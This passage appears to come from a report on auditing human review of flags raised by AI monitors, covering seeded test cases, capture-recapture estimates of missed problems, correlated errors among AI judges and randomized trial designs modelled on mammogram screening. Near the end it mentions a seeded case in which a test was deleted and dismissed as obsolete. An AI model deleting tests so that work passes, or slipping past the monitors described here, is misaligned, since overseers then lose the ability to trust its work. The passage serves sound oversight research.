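Telling reviewers which seeded cases they missed gives them the individual feedback that made pairs more effective in Cymek's experiment. Other kinds of feedback may do nothing. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that showing people where they had and hadn't looked did not help, even though many misses occur because people stop searching too early. A reviewer might gain just as little from learning how far she scrolled.

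### Estimating the problems that nobody found

Seeded cases measure how reviewers handle problems that the company already knows how to create. If two people review the same flags without seeing each other's decisions, the company can also estimate how many real problems both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of wild animal populations.

Suppose that one reviewer finds 40 real problems, the other finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40, or 60%. If she finds 60% of all problems, her 30 finds imply a total of 50. In general, with n₁ and n₂ for the two counts and m for the overlap:

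N = n₁ × n₂/m = 40 × 30/24 = 50

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so they missed about four. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version that suits small numbers better, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which comes to 49.8.

Chance alone can change the estimate of missed problems a lot. The estimate would be between six and seven if the overlap were 22 instead of 24, and about two if it were 26. Software engineers have used the method since the 1990s to estimate how many defects an inspection missed in a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) states that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors.

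Correlated errors are more serious, because they make the estimate too low. Problems that are easy for one reviewer are usually easy for the other, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many problems remain. Suppose there are 100 real problems, each reviewer catches 80, and their errors have the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured among AI judges. They find about 90 between them, with an overlap of about 70. The formula estimates a total of 91, which implies that they missed about one problem when they missed about ten.

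In the extreme case, some problems are invisible to both reviewers. If the queue in the first example also held 25 such problems, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate would still be 50. A company should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum.

False confirmations inflate the estimate. In the running example, two reviewers each confirm 107 flags, but only about 16 of these are the same. The formula then gives about 700 problems in a queue that has ten. The company has to investigate the confirmed flags before using the formula, and count only the real problems.

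The flags must also be chosen at random, since a risk score would pick out unusual ones. Finding 50 real problems would take about 25 days at 200 random second reviews a day and about 100 days at 50 reviews a day, so seeded cases will usually produce a result sooner.

### A randomized trial in a live queue

A randomized trial would be a better test than adopting the whole procedure and comparing the results with last year's, because the company's models, monitors and users would also have changed. Breast screening shows that such a trial can run during ordinary work. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether two readers would find more cancers if they read a batch of mammograms in opposite orders, so that they would not both be tired when they reached the same images. Software at 46 English centres chose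 the order at random just before a reader opened each batch.

The trial covered 1.19 million women in 37,688 batches. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read a batch in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read it in the same order, a difference that could easily be chance. The idea was plausible but showed no clear benefit, which is a good reason to test plausible ideas about flags too.

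The researchers also hid the comparison from the readers. Both readers worked backwards in some of the same-order batches, so a reader who noticed she was going backwards could not tell which group the batch was in.

Claims and owners are harder to randomize, because they affect the whole team. If half the flags in one queue had visible claims and half didn't, reviewers would use time saved on the first half to review the second. The company could instead switch the whole queue between its current system and the new procedure, choosing at random which comes first in each pair of weeks. It should leave Mondays out of the comparison, since the team may still be clearing flags from the previous week. Urgent flags should go to a named person on duty in every week of the trial.

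The main outcome could be the share of seeded problems that reviewers confirm within one working day of arrival. This counts a problem as missed whether nobody opened it or somebody misjudged it. The company should also record:

- the age of the oldest unclaimed flag of each type
- the collision rate
- the number of harmless flags that reviewers wrongly confirm
- the hours that reviewers and specialists spend
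- the share of confirmed problems that someone has fixed within a week

The length of the trial depends on how large an improvement the company wants to detect. It needs about 70 seeded problems under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 62% to 83%, the gap between random picking and one review each. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% takes about 900 under each, or about 45 weeks in total at ten a day on four days a week. Both sample sizes are too low if problems in the same week tend to be caught or missed together, for example because a reviewer is ill. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues allowed for similarity within batches by making their trial about 9% larger. Even for the bigger improvement, the company should run each system for at least six weeks so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual week.

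Second reviews are easier to test, because the software can randomize them flag by flag. The company could take seeded problems and attach a wrong dismissal with a plausible reason, such as a note that the deleted test was obsolete. Half the second reviewers would see the note and half would not. If those who saw it caught fewer problems, the company could measure how much hiding the first verdict helps. The mammogram studies could not measure this, because their second readers saw a decision without a written argument for it.
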